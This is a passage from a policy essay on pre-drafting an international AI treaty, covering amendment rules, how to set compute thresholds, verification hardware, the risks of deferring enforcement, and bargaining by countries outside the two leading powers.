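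Amendment rules are also suited to early drafting, because a government can judge a voting procedure more fairly before it knows which company the next change will hurt. States would still argue about vetoes, as they would have in 1963 even with more time to negotiate. But drafters could prepare two or three complete procedures, each with deadlines and a default if nobody acts, so that ministers only had to choose one.

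Advance drafting helps less with numbers, which can go out of date before the treaty is signed as well as after. A draft could instead supply a method for setting them. For example, it could leave the compute threshold blank and require experts to set it, in the month of signature, at a tenth of the smallest amount of computation known to have produced a model with a listed dangerous ability. The experts would still disagree about whether a model has the ability and how much computation it used, but they would be arguing about current models. The draft could also include a schedule for lowering the threshold after signature.

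Verifying compliance takes much more than drafting the rules. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that some of the necessary technology, such as chips that report how they are being used, does not exist at scale, and they suggest public investment or government purchasing to encourage it. A draft can list the devices that inspectors may install, but somebody has to build them and persuade both sides that they are secure. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article, proposes that governments design their AI agents to refuse actions that would breach a chosen treaty, but it also lists technical and legal obstacles to doing so. Such agents would not stop a state from secretly training a different model.

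Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that drafters defer difficult questions of enforcement, burden-sharing and sovereignty until states approve the text, which could make verification worse. Deferral would make drafting easier, but governments made a similar bargain in the Biological Weapons Convention and never got the inspections. Dividing the agreement into modules increases the danger, because leaders in a hurry can adopt a popular ban without the unpopular inspections. Drafters could reduce this danger by writing each limit and its checks as a single module, with a clause that ends the limit if inspections have not begun within a year.

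Unequal terms are the hardest flaw to remove by drafting because they mostly reflect unequal power. Wilkinson and colleagues note that poorer countries had little influence over the financial rules that followed the crisis of 2007–08, but were still subject to them. Many governments are still badly prepared. The United States sorted the world into three tiers for access to AI chips, and Leicht saw little sign that India contested its place in the second tier or that the EU vigorously opposed having its members split between tiers. He takes this as evidence that foreign ministries did not understand what was at stake.

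Countries outside the two leading powers could prepare their demands together, including a vote on amendments and access to existing models. Some of them have leverage because they control essential parts of the chip supply chain or could host the talks. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that a promise to share the benefits of AI may be hard to enforce later. These countries would therefore do better to ask for benefits that begin at signature, such as computing capacity on their own territory, than for a share of profits that may come in ten years.
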